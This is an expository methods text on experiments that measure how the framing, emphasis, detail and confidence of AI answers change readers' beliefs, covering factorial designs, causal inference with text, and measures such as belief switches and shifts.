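The opening of an AI answer works rather like a headline, because it tells the reader what the rest is about. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, tested what happens when a headline stresses a secondary point of an otherwise accurate article. In one news story, burglaries had risen by 0.2% in the past year after falling by 10% over a decade. Students read it under one of two true headlines, either "Downward trend in burglary rate" or "Number of burglaries going up".

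According to Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*, students who saw the misleading headlines scored 46% on a quiz about the news stories, compared with 58% for the rest. But students still drew the right conclusion, predicting that burglaries would fall the following year, whichever headline they had read.

The students also read opinion pieces, for which the pattern reversed. One piece contrasted a citizen's worries about genetically modified food with a scientist's assurance that it was safe. Its headline was either "GM foods are safe" or "GM foods may pose long-term health risks". The headline made no difference to what students remembered, but those who saw the second one predicted much higher future costs to public health than the evidence in the article justified.

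A researcher who tested only memory would have missed the effect of opinion-piece headlines, and one who asked only for predictions would have missed the effect of news headlines. The likely reason is that readers can check the burglary headline against the figures below it, but have to decide whom to believe when an article quotes two people who disagree. *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* attributes the lingering influence of headlines largely to the advance organizer effect, in which what people read first shapes how they take in the rest.

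The experiment had only 51 students, so it could reliably detect only large effects, and significant results from small samples tend to exaggerate the size of an effect. The reversal between news and opinion is interesting but needs to be tested in a larger study. A second experiment, with 47 students, found that a headline about a criminal made people rate a photograph of the victim more negatively, even though the article made clear which person was the victim.

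### Alarming articles that alarmed nobody

Plausible predictions about framing often fail. Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues (2025), in *A Beacon of Trustworthiness in a Sea of Disinformation*, expected alarming news about AI-generated disinformation to make people less sure what is true, and therefore more inclined to trust professional journalism. They preregistered the experiment and ran it in June 2023 with 658 people in the Netherlands. Each person read either a control article about older workers or one of five articles about generative AI, which had a neutral, alarmist, reassuring, gain or loss frame.

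Participants then saw four captioned news pictures, two of them AI-generated. They judged whether each was real and said how certain they were, from 0 to 100. None of the articles significantly changed their certainty. Trust in journalism was 0.44 points lower than in the control group (about 0.37 standard deviations) after the alarmist article and 0.35 points lower (about 0.29 standard deviations) after the loss-framed one. The researchers had expected trust to rise. The articles had no significant effect on scepticism or cynicism about journalism, on plans to use it, or on how much people valued its principles.

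The fall in trust is weak evidence of a framing effect. The control article was about a different subject, so the comparison mixes the effect of the alarmist frame with the effect of reading about AI at all. Comparing the AI articles with one another comes closer to isolating the frame, and those comparisons showed no significant differences. There were also 30 comparisons with the control group (five articles times six outcomes), and one or two would be expected to look significant by chance even if none of the articles had any effect.

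The null results don't rule out an effect either. With about 110 readers per article, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.38, and it could easily have missed a five-point shift on the certainty scale.

Before the debriefing, the researchers also asked participants how the articles came across. On three of the four questions, participants perceived the frames as intended. They could tell that an article was alarmist, but reading it didn't measurably change how certain they were about the pictures. If the researchers had measured only perceived slant, as the study of 24 AI models in the previous section did, they would have had a clear result and no sign that the articles lacked the predicted effect.

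### Is emphasis just information?

Some scholars think that emphasis framing is not a distinct phenomenon. Suppose one group reads that a rally would exercise free speech and another reads that it would endanger the public. The groups have read different arguments, so if their opinions differ, the simplest explanation is that the arguments persuaded them, and calling the arguments frames adds nothing. On this view, only equivalence framing should be called framing, because it keeps the information the same. The communication researchers Michael Cacciatore, Dietram Scheufele and Shanto Iyengar made a similar case in 2016. Thomas Leeper and Rune Slothuus subtitled a 2015 working paper "How Information More than Emphasis Changes Opinions".

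Nelson and colleagues believe their rally experiment shows that a story can influence people without informing them, by changing how much weight they give to facts they already have. Most Americans already know that free speech is a constitutional right and that Klan rallies can turn violent. But viewers may also learn from footage of a tense crowd that this particular rally is likely to turn violent.

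Researchers can answer this objection better by giving everyone the same facts and varying only their order and prominence, as in the Drug X answers. Any difference in belief then can't come from what the answers state, but it could still come from what readers infer. A patient may reasonably conclude that the bleeding must be serious because the answer started with it. So a weaker form of the objection still applies, including to equivalence framing, as the "200 people will be saved" example shows.

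The dispute over whether information or emphasis causes the effect hardly matters for measuring whether two AI answers leave readers with different beliefs, because the effect is the same size either way. But it matters a great deal for fixing the problem. If patients who read only about bleeding think badly of Drug X because they don't know it prevents strokes, adding a sentence about strokes should help. If they already know about this benefit but give it little weight, the extra sentence may do nothing, and the answer needs a different opening or structure.

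### Answers that people ask for

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the subject and gave participants the text to read. A person who consults an AI system has picked the subject, worded the question and presumably wants to use the answer.

Random assignment still works in that setting. Participants can type their own question about Drug X, and a computer can then randomly choose which of two prepared answers they see. The control group should read something about the same drug, to avoid the ambiguity in the Dutch study. Since Ecker and colleagues found that a headline can affect what readers remember without affecting what they conclude, and vice versa, researchers would be wise to measure both, and to measure them again some weeks later.

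The size of the effects is much harder to apply to AI answers. There is reason to expect larger effects, because an AI user typically gets a single answer with no competing one, often on a subject she knows little about, and may act on it within minutes, before the effect has had time to fade. But she can also ask a follow-up question, unlike a newspaper reader, and a patient deciding about her own treatment may read more carefully than a student in an experiment. Both could make the effects smaller.

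A reader's question may also frame the issue. Someone who types "Is Drug X dangerous?" is already thinking about harm, so opening the answer with bleeding may add little to the weight she gives bleeding, while opening with strokes might influence her more. An experiment that gives the same two answers to people who didn't ask a question could mismeasure both effects.

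## Isolating the effect of one feature of an answer

The two answers about Drug X differ in more than their order, because each gives a relative figure ("halves" or "doubles") only for the outcome it opens with. If their readers' average beliefs are 56 and 47, the experiment has measured the effect of replacing one whole answer with the other, but not how much of the 9-point gap comes from the opening and how much from the relative figure. A company that wanted to close the gap would need to know this, because it might tell its model to stop using relative figures and find that most of the gap remained.

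### Whole answers and single features

Write $Y_i(x)$ for the belief that reader $i$ would hold after reading text $x$. Random assignment is enough to estimate the reader effect of one whole answer compared with another, $E[Y_i(x_1) - Y_i(x_0)]$, however many differences there are between the two texts. To define the effect of one feature, we have to split the text in two. Let $t$ be the feature under study, say 1 if the answer opens with strokes and 0 if it opens with bleeding, and let $u$ be everything else in the text that influences readers, such as its length, tone and facts. The belief becomes $Y_i(t,u)$, and the effect of the feature is

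$$E[Y_i(1,U) - Y_i(0,U)],$$

where $U$ is the same in both terms.

Readers only encounter a frame as part of a text, so an experimenter can randomly assign texts to readers but can't randomly assign the frame alone. Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, call such a feature a latent treatment and show that randomizing the texts is not enough to identify its effect. If answers that open by mentioning strokes also tend to be longer, length distorts the comparison, much as drinking distorted the comparison of marijuana smokers with everyone else.

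Reframing an answer usually changes other features of it too. A writer who moves strokes to the top may add a sentence on what a stroke is, which makes the answer longer and adds a fact. Using a language model to do the reframing doesn't solve this. Imai and Nakamura (2024) point out in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* that a model learns which words go together in real texts, so an instruction to change one concept may change related ones too.

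### A frame that gets the credit for length

Suppose the original answer about Drug X is short and opens with bleeding. A researcher asks a model to rewrite it to open with strokes, and the new version is twice as long because it also explains how the trial worked. The table gives invented numbers for readers' average belief, from 0 to 100, after reading each of four possible versions.

| | Opens with bleeding | Opens with strokes |
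|---|---|---|
| Short | 50 | 53 |
| Long | 55 | 58 |

The researcher has only the original and the rewrite, so she compares 50 with 58 and attributes the 8-point difference to the frame. The frame caused 3 of those points, and the extra length caused the other 5. Her randomization was sound, but her comparison measures the combined effect of frame and length, and recruiting more readers would only make that estimate more precise. The error can also reverse the sign of the result. If the extra length had lowered belief by 5 points, the same comparison would have given −2, and she would have concluded that opening with the benefit lowers belief.

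Researchers can fix this by writing all four versions and randomly assigning readers to them, which is called a factorial design. Comparing versions within each row gives the frame's effect at a fixed length. The design also uses readers efficiently, because each one counts towards the estimates for both frame and length. But detecting small effects still takes many readers. With the standard deviation of 22.5 points from the earlier example, a researcher would need about 1,770 readers for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect.

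In the table, the frame adds 3 points to short and long answers alike. Suppose instead that the long version opening with strokes scored 64. The frame would then add 3 points to a short answer and 9 to a long one, and it would have no single effect. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, use an average called the average marginal component effect:

$$\sum_{u} E[Y(1,u) - Y(0,u)]\, m(u),$$

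where $m(u)$ is the weight that the researcher gives to each combination of other features. If half of all answers are long, the effect is 6 points. If only a tenth are, it is 3.6. For an audit, the sensible weights are probably the shares of long and short answers that the model gives in real use, which an outside researcher may not know. Finding out whether the frame's effect depends on length is also expensive: detecting a 3-point difference between its effects in short and long answers takes about 7,000 readers.

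*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes an experiment by Xu and colleagues that varied two features of messages correcting health misinformation. The review reports that the 543 participants were more likely to adopt the corrected belief after a two-sided message, which raises an opposing view in order to answer it, than after a one-sided one. Corrections also worked better when they were attributed to a government health authority than when they were attributed to a chatbot or to no particular source. The effect of the source is easy to isolate because a researcher can change the label without changing any other word. The effect of sidedness is harder to isolate because a two-sided message will normally be longer and contain more facts. Varying the source as well does not separate the effect of sidedness from that of length.

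A full factorial design also grows quickly. Four features with two settings each require 16 versions, and ten require 1,024.

### Small edits

An easier approach is to change as little as possible. The researcher swaps two sentences, counts the words, and asks a separate group of raters whether the versions differ in tone, clarity or completeness. This assumes nothing else that matters to readers has changed.

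Even changing the order of two sentences can be awkward. The benefit-first answer about Drug X ends with "Serious bleeding was more common with the drug, at 2% compared with 1%." If that sentence comes first, readers can no longer tell that the 1% refers to people on a placebo or that the figures come from a five-year trial, so both sentences have to be rewritten.

Raters also assess only the features that the researcher asks about, and a small panel can easily miss differences between the versions. With 30 raters for each version, a difference in perceived tone of half a standard deviation would fail to reach significance about half the time. A finding of no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the versions match. Reporting the confidence interval for each rating would be more informative.

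### Many texts for each frame

Even if the edit changes only the feature being studied, the result still comes from one text about one drug. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles that used text as a treatment, published in two leading political science journals from 2015 to 2019. Of the 29 survey experiments, 97% used a single text for each condition. In 66%, an unmeasured feature of the text could have caused the effect that the researchers attributed to the feature they were studying.

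Fong and Grimmer explain that treating such an experiment as evidence about a frame in general requires two assumptions. The first, *no aliasing*, is that whatever else changes along with the frame has no effect on readers. The second, *no interaction*, is that the frame's effect doesn't depend on the rest of the text. The naive comparison of 50 with 58 violates the no-aliasing assumption, and the version of the table with 64 violates the no-interaction assumption.

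They mainly recommend writing many texts for each condition. They did this in an experiment on whether telling Americans about existing US legal commitments makes them more willing to support protesters in Hong Kong. Because the texts varied, they could measure other features of the texts and adjust for them afterwards. They ran the experiment twice and found a substantial effect both times.

Using many texts also gives a more honest margin of error. Every text has quirks, such as a clumsy phrase or a vivid verb, that move its readers a little. If $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation among readers of the same text and $\sigma_x$ is the standard deviation of the quirks' effects, then with $n$ readers and $k$ texts for each frame, the standard error of the frame's effect is roughly

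$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_r^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma_x^2}{k}}.$$

If each frame has 200 readers and one text, with $\sigma_r$ at 22.5 points and $\sigma_x$ at 3, the 95% interval is about 9.4 points either side of the estimate. A researcher who ignores the quirks of individual texts would report 4.4. Adding readers shrinks only the first term, so even a million readers would leave an interval of about 8.3 points either side. With 20 texts for each frame and 10 readers for each text, the same 400 people give an interval of 4.8 points either side.

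Testing many answers per frame suits AI models, because a model rarely writes the same answer twice. A researcher can generate 20 answers under each of two instructions and treat them as a sample of what users would get. But sampling averages out only accidental differences. If the model writes longer answers whenever it opens by discussing strokes, all 20 of those answers will tend to be longer, and the researcher will still attribute any effect of length to the frame.

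In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, Wibisono and Wang (2026) question whether the effect of one exact text is worth estimating. Their example is a lecturer who wants a course description that attracts students. Descriptions rarely recur across courses, so the records contain almost nothing to compare, and no university would want to use the most effective description for every course. Wibisono and Wang instead define the effect of a feature as the effect of shifting the distribution of texts. For formality, each description gets a score, such as the share of raters who would call it formal. Turning the feature on gives more weight to descriptions with high scores, and turning it off gives more weight to those with low scores. The effect is the difference in average enrolment between the two weightings.

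Changing the instructions given to a chatbot has much the same result, since it makes some kinds of answer more common and others rarer. But the measured effect of formality then includes the effects of other features that tend to accompany it. Wibisono and Wang limit this problem by holding a description's content fixed and searching only among features of its style. That is reasonable for course descriptions, but an answer's emphasis depends partly on its content.

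### Features found after the fact

Often the researcher doesn't know in advance which feature to study. She might read 40 answers and notice that the ones that raised belief in Drug X mention talking to a doctor. Egami and colleagues use the term "codebook function" for a rule that sorts texts into categories, such as those that mention talking to a doctor and those that don't. It can be a set of instructions for human coders, a list of words or a machine learning model.

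A researcher who searches through enough features will always find some that seem to change readers' beliefs, even if none of them do. And if her categories depend on which readers happened to get which texts, a different random assignment would have led her to study a different treatment. Egami and colleagues recommend splitting the data at random, using one part to find the features and the other, only once, to estimate their effects.

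Splitting the data in this way can require a further experiment. In a study of attitudes to punishing illegal immigrants, the researchers used one half of the data to label categories in people's written explanations, then found that some labels didn't fit the other half. Relabelling at that stage would have defeated the purpose of the split, so they ran a new experiment with another 1,000 people.

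A split can't show that the chosen feature is what readers responded to. To show that, Egami and colleagues must assume *sufficiency*, meaning that texts in the same category get the same response on average. Suppose the feature is military service in a politician's biography. Two biographies that mention it belong to the same category even if one adds that the politician was dishonourably discharged, but voters are unlikely to react to both in the same way.

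### What chat logs leave open

Companies and researchers have many real conversations, and correlating features of the answers with users' opinions is much cheaper than running an experiment. In Wang's *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (2026), US adults used ChatGPT to evaluate climate claims. Automated classifiers scored ChatGPT's responses for positive tone, formality, appeals to authority, richness of meaning and other features, and participants rated how credible they found the claims and the responses. After accounting for individual differences, a more positive tone and richer meaning correlated with higher perceived credibility. Appeals to authority correlated with slightly less extreme climate attitudes.

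The study took place in an online experiment, but the experiment didn't randomize these features, because ChatGPT produced them in reply to what each person typed. Someone with moderate, undecided views might ask where a claim comes from, and ChatGPT would then name more scientific bodies. Moderate attitudes would therefore correlate with appeals to authority even if the appeals influenced no one. Wang found that acceptance of the scientific consensus, attention to climate change, familiarity with ChatGPT and age all predicted perceived credibility, but two people who match on all of these can still ask different questions. Richer answers are also likely to be longer, so any effect of richness would still be mixed with the effect of length. Wang writes that individual differences "primarily" drove perceptions of credibility, but correlations can't support that strong a claim. Perceived credibility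 is also an opinion of the text, so even a causal effect on it wouldn't show a change in what readers believe about climate change.

Researchers can still use the logs to find features to test in a randomized experiment. Sometimes, though, the logs contain no conversations without a given feature to serve as a comparison. For *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues*, researchers coded the persuasive appeals in students' conversations with ChatGPT about flu vaccination and climate change. Appeals to coherence appeared in all 149 transcripts on both issues, so nobody can estimate the effect of such appeals from these data.

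### When adjustment leaves nothing to compare

Researchers use statistical adjustment to try to correct an imperfect comparison by comparing similar texts. To adjust for length, they compare long answers that open with strokes to long answers that open with bleeding, and likewise for short answers. They can't list everything that matters in a text, so the natural step is to adjust for its embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model uses to represent the text's meaning and style.

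Using an embedding to adjust for a text's other features can fail because the embedding also records the feature being studied. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) illustrates this with product reviews such as "I loved this book!" and "I hated this movie!" Suppose a researcher wants to know whether positive reviews increase sales. Books and films sell at different rates and may attract different shares of positive reviews, so the researcher should adjust for the type of product. A good embedding records the type of product, but it also records "loved" and "hated". No positive review then has a negative counterpart with a similar embedding, so the researcher can't make the adjustment.

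The propensity score is the probability that a text has the feature, given everything the researcher adjusts for. A fair comparison requires *overlap*, meaning scores that stay away from 0 and 1. Neubrander and colleagues prove that the share of texts with scores between $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ is at most $R/\alpha$, where $R$ is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve in guessing the feature from the embedding. If a classifier guesses wrong only 1% of the time, at most 10% of the texts have scores between 0.1 and 0.9. Many estimators weight texts with the feature by the inverse of the score, and texts without it by the inverse of one minus the score. A text that has the feature despite a score of 0.01 therefore counts a hundred times, and a few such texts can determine the result. A cruder embedding restores overlap but may miss features the researcher needs to adjust for.

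Neubrander and colleagues hide the words that define the feature before the model learns its representation. With "loved" and "hated" blanked out, the two reviews still differ in product, but their sentiment is no longer visible. The researchers warn against removing everything that predicts the feature, because product type also predicts sentiment and an analyst needs that information. Their method works best for features that a word list can define, and a word list can't define the order of the sentences about strokes and bleeding.

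Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, start earlier, by generating texts that differ mainly in the feature of interest. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which correspond to recognizable concepts. They then steer the model by turning one feature up by a chosen amount while it writes. They generated 607,500 texts by applying 25 steering strengths to texts from council meetings, political advertisements and Reddit. Features from the model's middle layers generally gave the best combination of control and readable prose. But steering is rarely "surgical", as they put it, because it tends to change other features too, so adjustment is still necessary.

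To preserve overlap, Feldman and colleagues residualize the embedding, which means predicting each of its numbers from the treatment and keeping only the remainder. With just two versions of a feature, this is the same as subtracting each group's average. But if answers that open with strokes are longer on average, residualizing removes that average difference from the controls, and the effect of length on readers is again counted as an effect of the frame. Feldman and colleagues prove that the bias can't exceed $2L\delta$, where $\delta$ is how far the two groups still differ in other features after adjustment and $L$ is how strongly readers react to such differences. Nobody knows either value in practice, but if 100 extra words changed belief by at most 2 points and the groups still differed by 50 words, the bias would be at most 2 points.

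Their simulations showed much less bias with residualized embeddings than with raw ones. However, they replaced human readers with artificial outcomes computed from the residualized embeddings. Those outcomes therefore didn't depend on the average differences that residualizing removes, so the test couldn't measure any harm from removing them.

Imai and Nakamura take the representation from inside the model that wrote the text. Their method goes as follows:

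1. An open model, in their case Meta's Llama 3, writes the texts, or repeats existing texts word for word.
2. Randomly chosen people read and rate them.
3. A neural network compresses the model's internal representation of each text into a shorter summary. It learns to predict readers' ratings, separately for texts with and without the feature.
4. The researcher estimates propensity scores from the summary and combines them with the predicted ratings to get the effect.

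The third step protects the overlap because it doesn't train the network to predict the feature. Older methods train the network to predict both the feature and the rating, which puts information about the feature into the summary. Repeating texts word for word also lets researchers use the method on answers from ChatGPT or Claude, whose internal representations outsiders can't see.

Imai and Nakamura applied this to an earlier experiment in which 1,886 people rated politicians' biographies from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They estimated the effect of military experience on the ratings and compared their results with those from two older methods based on BERT, an earlier language model.

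| Method | Estimated effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Imai and Nakamura | 4.9 | 1.9 to 8.6 |
| BERT, predicted ratings only | −4.3 | −4.31 to −4.24 |
| BERT, with propensity scores | 45.7 | 33.7 to 57.7 |

The three estimates from the same ratings were a modest benefit, a modest harm and a change of nearly half the scale. For the BERT methods, all 5,291 ratings had an estimated propensity score below 0.01 or above 0.99, so there was no overlap. The second estimate's interval is also implausibly narrow, since only 362 of the ratings were of biographies that mentioned the military. Only the first estimate is believable, although nobody knows the true effect. In simulations with a known effect, that method's 95% intervals contained the effect about 95% of the time.

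That success depended on *separability*, meaning that the feature can change while the other influential features stay the same. When Imai and Nakamura simulated a feature that overlapped heavily with the others, all the methods performed badly, including theirs. Emphasis may often be such a feature. In an answer of fixed length, more words about bleeding means fewer about something else, so no method can estimate the effect of one with the other held constant. Extreme propensity scores are a partial warning of this. A more direct check is to have a person or a model edit only the feature, collect ratings of the edited texts, and see whether the estimate stays the same. This check is itself a minimal-edit experiment, which suggests that for AI answers, where new texts cost almost nothing, it is better to design the comparison well from the start than to correct it afterwards.

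### Compared with what?

The size of an effect depends on the comparison used to measure it. Suppose belief in Drug X averages 56 after the benefit-first answer, 47 after the harm-first answer, 55 after a hospital leaflet and 52 among people who read nothing. The effect of the benefit-first answer is then 9 points compared with the harm-first answer, 1 point compared with the leaflet and 4 points compared with reading nothing.

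People who read nothing are not a neutral baseline, because their beliefs reflect whatever they have already picked up, perhaps from the manufacturer's advertising. Comparing readers of the answer with them also counts everything the answer teaches as part of its effect. An ideal answer would change the beliefs of misinformed people a great deal, so a large effect against this baseline does not show that the answer is biased.

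Comparing readers' beliefs with their earlier ones has the same drawback, and asking them twice may itself change their answers. In the study of 149 transcripts, students' misconceptions about flu vaccination fell after they talked to ChatGPT (Cohen's d = −0.56), while those about climate change stayed the same.

A human-written text has its own frame and often appears in a different format from an AI answer. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compared information that appeared to come from a chatbot, a voice assistant or a static online encyclopedia, and found that the conversational formats made it seem more credible. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* reports no such overall advantage for the chatbot format. Because the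 evidence is divided, it is safest to show the human text in the same chat window and under the same label as the AI answer.

A mirrored answer, such as the harm-first version of the benefit-first one, keeps the format constant and can match the length, so it is the best baseline for testing whether framing matters. But the 9-point gap doesn't show which answer leaves people with a more accurate view, and the midpoint between the two isn't necessarily accurate either. When the evidence strongly favors one side, it may be impossible to write a mirrored answer without misleading people. For example, any answer that argued smoking doesn't cause cancer would mislead them.

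The relevant baseline for measuring AI's effect on public opinion is what people would have read otherwise, often the results of a web search. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) compared a personalized climate chatbot with no intervention, a web search and a generic chatbot. Only the personalized chatbot raised people's knowledge of which actions cut emissions most, yet it did no better than web search at improving their understanding. Both findings can be true because one treatment's effect can be statistically significant and another's fall just short, even when the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Reporting only the comparison with no intervention would make the chatbot look like an improvement on what people already had.

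## Measuring a change of belief

So far, readers of the Drug X answers have been asked only whether the drug would do more good than harm. Researchers could ask many other questions, and the same two answers might have a large effect on replies to one question and none on replies to another. Researchers also have to decide when to ask, and whether to ask before people read an answer as well.

### Seven outcomes

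Studies of persuasion use "belief" for at least seven different outcomes. Suppose a patient called Nadia reads the harm-first answer. For each outcome, the table gives a question that measures it and a way it could change while the other six stay the same.

| Outcome | Question | How it could change alone |
|---|---|---|
| Factual belief | Out of 100 people who take Drug X for five years, how many have a serious bleed? | Nadia had thought 1 and now says 2, a difference too small to matter to her. |
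| Inference beyond the text | Is Drug X risky for people who also take aspirin? | She knew the figures already, but an answer that opens with bleeding makes her suspect that aspirin would add to it. She doesn't take aspirin. |
| Confidence | How sure are you of your estimate? | She said 2 before and after, but the first time she was guessing. |
| Attitude | How do you feel about Drug X, from cold to warm? | She accepts the same figures and still plans to take the drug, but it now makes her uneasy. |
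| Policy support | Should insurers pay for Drug X without a bleeding test? | She likes the drug as much as before but now thinks a test is sensible. |
| Intention | Do you plan to start this month? | Her opinion of the drug is the same, but she has dental surgery soon and decides to wait. |
| Behaviour | Did she collect the prescription? | She still means to start, but keeps putting off the trip to the pharmacy. |

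In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), researchers told some participants how often an AI system's recommendations were right. For one kind of recommendation, this raised participants' stated belief in the system's accuracy by 5.8 points on a 0 to 100 scale but made no meaningful difference to how they used the advice. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) measured participants' accuracy with and without an AI system's help. They judged items more accurately while the system was assisting them, but their accuracy on new items without it declined over four weeks.

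Measuring behaviour instead of attitudes can reverse a recommendation about how to persuade people. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 UK adults talked to AI models, most of them instructed to persuade people to sign a real petition. In the second of two experiments, these conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. Giving people information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures (16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others). Across conditions, the correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second.

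Those correlations come from only 15 and 8 conditions, so they are compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a fairly strong positive one. The gap is more believable because attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already did. Finding no change in belief therefore doesn't rule out a change in what people do.

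### Switches and shifts

Even a single question allows two natural ways to count a change of belief. A belief switch is a move from one side of the question to the other. A belief shift is a change in how strongly someone holds a view, whether or not they change sides.

In 2025, a team of researchers gave both terms exact definitions. They subtract 50 from each rating on a 0 to 100 scale, so that positive numbers mean agreement with a claim and negative numbers mean disagreement. Let $x_i$ be the reader's initial belief, $x_p$ the belief after reading, and $a$ the AI's stance, which is 1 if its response supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it. A switch occurs when

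$$x_p \cdot x_i < 0,$$

and the shift is

$$a\,(x_p - x_i).$$

Suppose an answer supports the claim that Drug X does more good than harm. Leila reads it and her belief in the claim rises from 45 to 55, which counts as a switch because it crosses 50. Tom's belief rises from 5 to 45, which doesn't count as a switch. Tom's shift is four times as large as Leila's, but a measure that counts only switches would record no change for him.

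Other researchers define "belief shift" differently. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), it means movement relative to the truth, with negative numbers for movement towards it. A reader persuaded by a false AI answer has moved towards that answer but away from the truth, so averages from studies that measure movement towards the AI's answer are not comparable with averages from studies that measure movement relative to the truth.

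### Detail and confidence

The team tested its measures in a preregistered online experiment with 304 US adults. Each participant rated 24 claims, read an AI response to each, and rated the claim again. Some were factual claims to check, and others were opinions from a Reddit debating forum. The responses came in two levels of detail and three levels of confidence, and every participant saw all six combinations. A low-detail response had one key fact and one citation, while a high-detail one had at least two of each, plus statistics. Low-confidence responses contained hedges such as "I'm not sure", and high-confidence ones contained phrases such as "Undoubtedly". Medium-confidence responses contained neither, which is how the model wrote by default.

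| Stated confidence | Average belief shift (points) | Belief switches | Influence reported by readers (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10.6 | comparison level | 57 |
| Medium | 15.6 | odds about 2.1 times as high | 63 |
| High | 13.2 | no significant difference | 62 |

High detail also multiplied the odds of a switch by about 2.4 and added 3.7 points to the average shift. Detailed answers in plain wording therefore changed beliefs most.

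Whether emphatic wording influences readers depends on how we measure influence. Emphatic wording produced larger shifts than hedging did, but not clearly more switches, and readers thought it had influenced them about as much as plain wording had. One possible reason is that "undoubtedly" makes people who already agree more certain, which counts as a shift but not as a switch. An auditor who recorded only switches might conclude that emphatic answers are no more influential than hedged ones.

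The evidence that emphatic answers reverse fewer stances than plain ones is weaker than it looks, because the analysis compared each type with low-confidence answers, not with each other. The effect of detail is only partly a framing effect, because the detailed answers contained extra facts. The confidence comparison is closer to pure framing, since the team changed the tone and tried to keep the content the same.

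The team also sorted every response into one of five categories:

- **Flip** (21.0%): the reader moved from the opposite side to the AI's side.
- **Reinforcement** (28.7%): the reader already agreed with the AI and became more certain.
- **Weakening** (9.0%): the reader still disagreed, but less strongly.
- **Unchanged** (22.1%): the rating stayed the same.
- **Deviation** (19.3%): the reader moved away from the AI's stance.

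Reinforcement and weakening together make up 37.7% of responses, so people more often moved towards the AI without changing sides than by changing sides. The average shift does not separate these two kinds of movement. Most changes in belief strength were between 0 and 25 points, with a smaller cluster around 50 points from people who switched sides.

Participants' beliefs shifted more on factual claims (15.4 points) than on opinions (10.9 points). This doesn't show that people are generally easier to influence about facts, because the AI was always right about the factual claims and participants earned a bonus for accuracy only on those claims.

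### Readers who moved the wrong way

Participants' beliefs moved away from the AI's stance after almost a fifth of responses, partly because participants misread the stance. After each response, they said which side the AI had taken, and they were wrong 9.8% of the time. When they misread the stance, their belief moved away from it in 75% of cases, compared with 13% when they read it correctly. Someone who thinks a response supports a claim when it opposes it will naturally move in the wrong direction. Classifying responses by the stance readers perceived reduces the share of movements away from the AI's stance from 19.3% to 12.2%.

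People who were less certain at the start misread the stance more often, while the response's detail and confidence made no clear difference. Uncertain readers may know less about the subject and so find it harder to tell what a response implies. Or some participants may have clicked carelessly, which could produce both ratings near the midpoint and wrong answers about the stance.

Hedging had a separate effect. About 23% of low-confidence responses led to deviation, compared with roughly 17.5% at each of the other levels. Some of the deviation is probably noise, because people rarely put a slider in exactly the same place twice. The experiment had no group that rated the claims twice without reading a response, so the amount of noise is unknown.

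### Asking before and after

In an after-only design, researchers ask participants what they believe once, after they read the text, and compare the groups. In a before-and-after design, they also ask beforehand and account for each person's starting point.

A before-and-after design still needs a control group. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) studied people who believed a conspiracy theory and rated their belief at 50 or above. Some of them will have given an unusually high first rating by chance, so the average tends to fall on the second rating even if nothing has happened in between. This is called regression to the mean. In the second of the paper's two experiments, belief fell by 14.6 points among people an AI model argued with and by 1.4 points among people who chatted with it about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. Regression to the mean therefore explains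 very little of the fall.

Of the conspiracy believers who started above the midpoint, 23.1% ended below it after the argument, compared with 1.5% in the control group. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK discussed policy with an AI model, and 48% of those who had opposed the policy ended up supporting it. Yet the average effect compared with a control group was about 13 points in both studies. The conspiracy believers started at about 81, and may have switched less often partly because they had further to go to reach the midpoint. Switch rates are therefore hard to interpret without the starting positions.

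The first question may prompt new thoughts, and someone who has just said 60 may feel pressure to stay near 60 for consistency. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, found no significant bias of this kind in six experiments. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, tested this with 13,163 Americans, randomly assigning who got the question beforehand. Asking first made effects about 20% smaller on average, with a 95% interval from 11.5% to 28.5%. One of their experiments compared positive and negative framings of genetically modified food, and its effects were 10% to 20% smaller across three samples. Putting more questions between the two measurements did not reduce this shrinkage.

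Jordan and colleagues still recommend before-and-after designs in most cases, because these designs roughly halved the standard error. A precise estimate that is a little too small will usually be closer to the truth than a very noisy one that is right on average.

### How many readers an experiment needs

The trade-off is easiest to see in the number of readers. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $d$ at the 5% significance level, an after-only experiment with two groups needs about

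$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

readers in each. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80%. Take a $d$ of 0.14, which is just over 3 points if the standard deviation is 22.5. Then $n$ is 15.7 divided by 0.0196, or about 800 readers per group.

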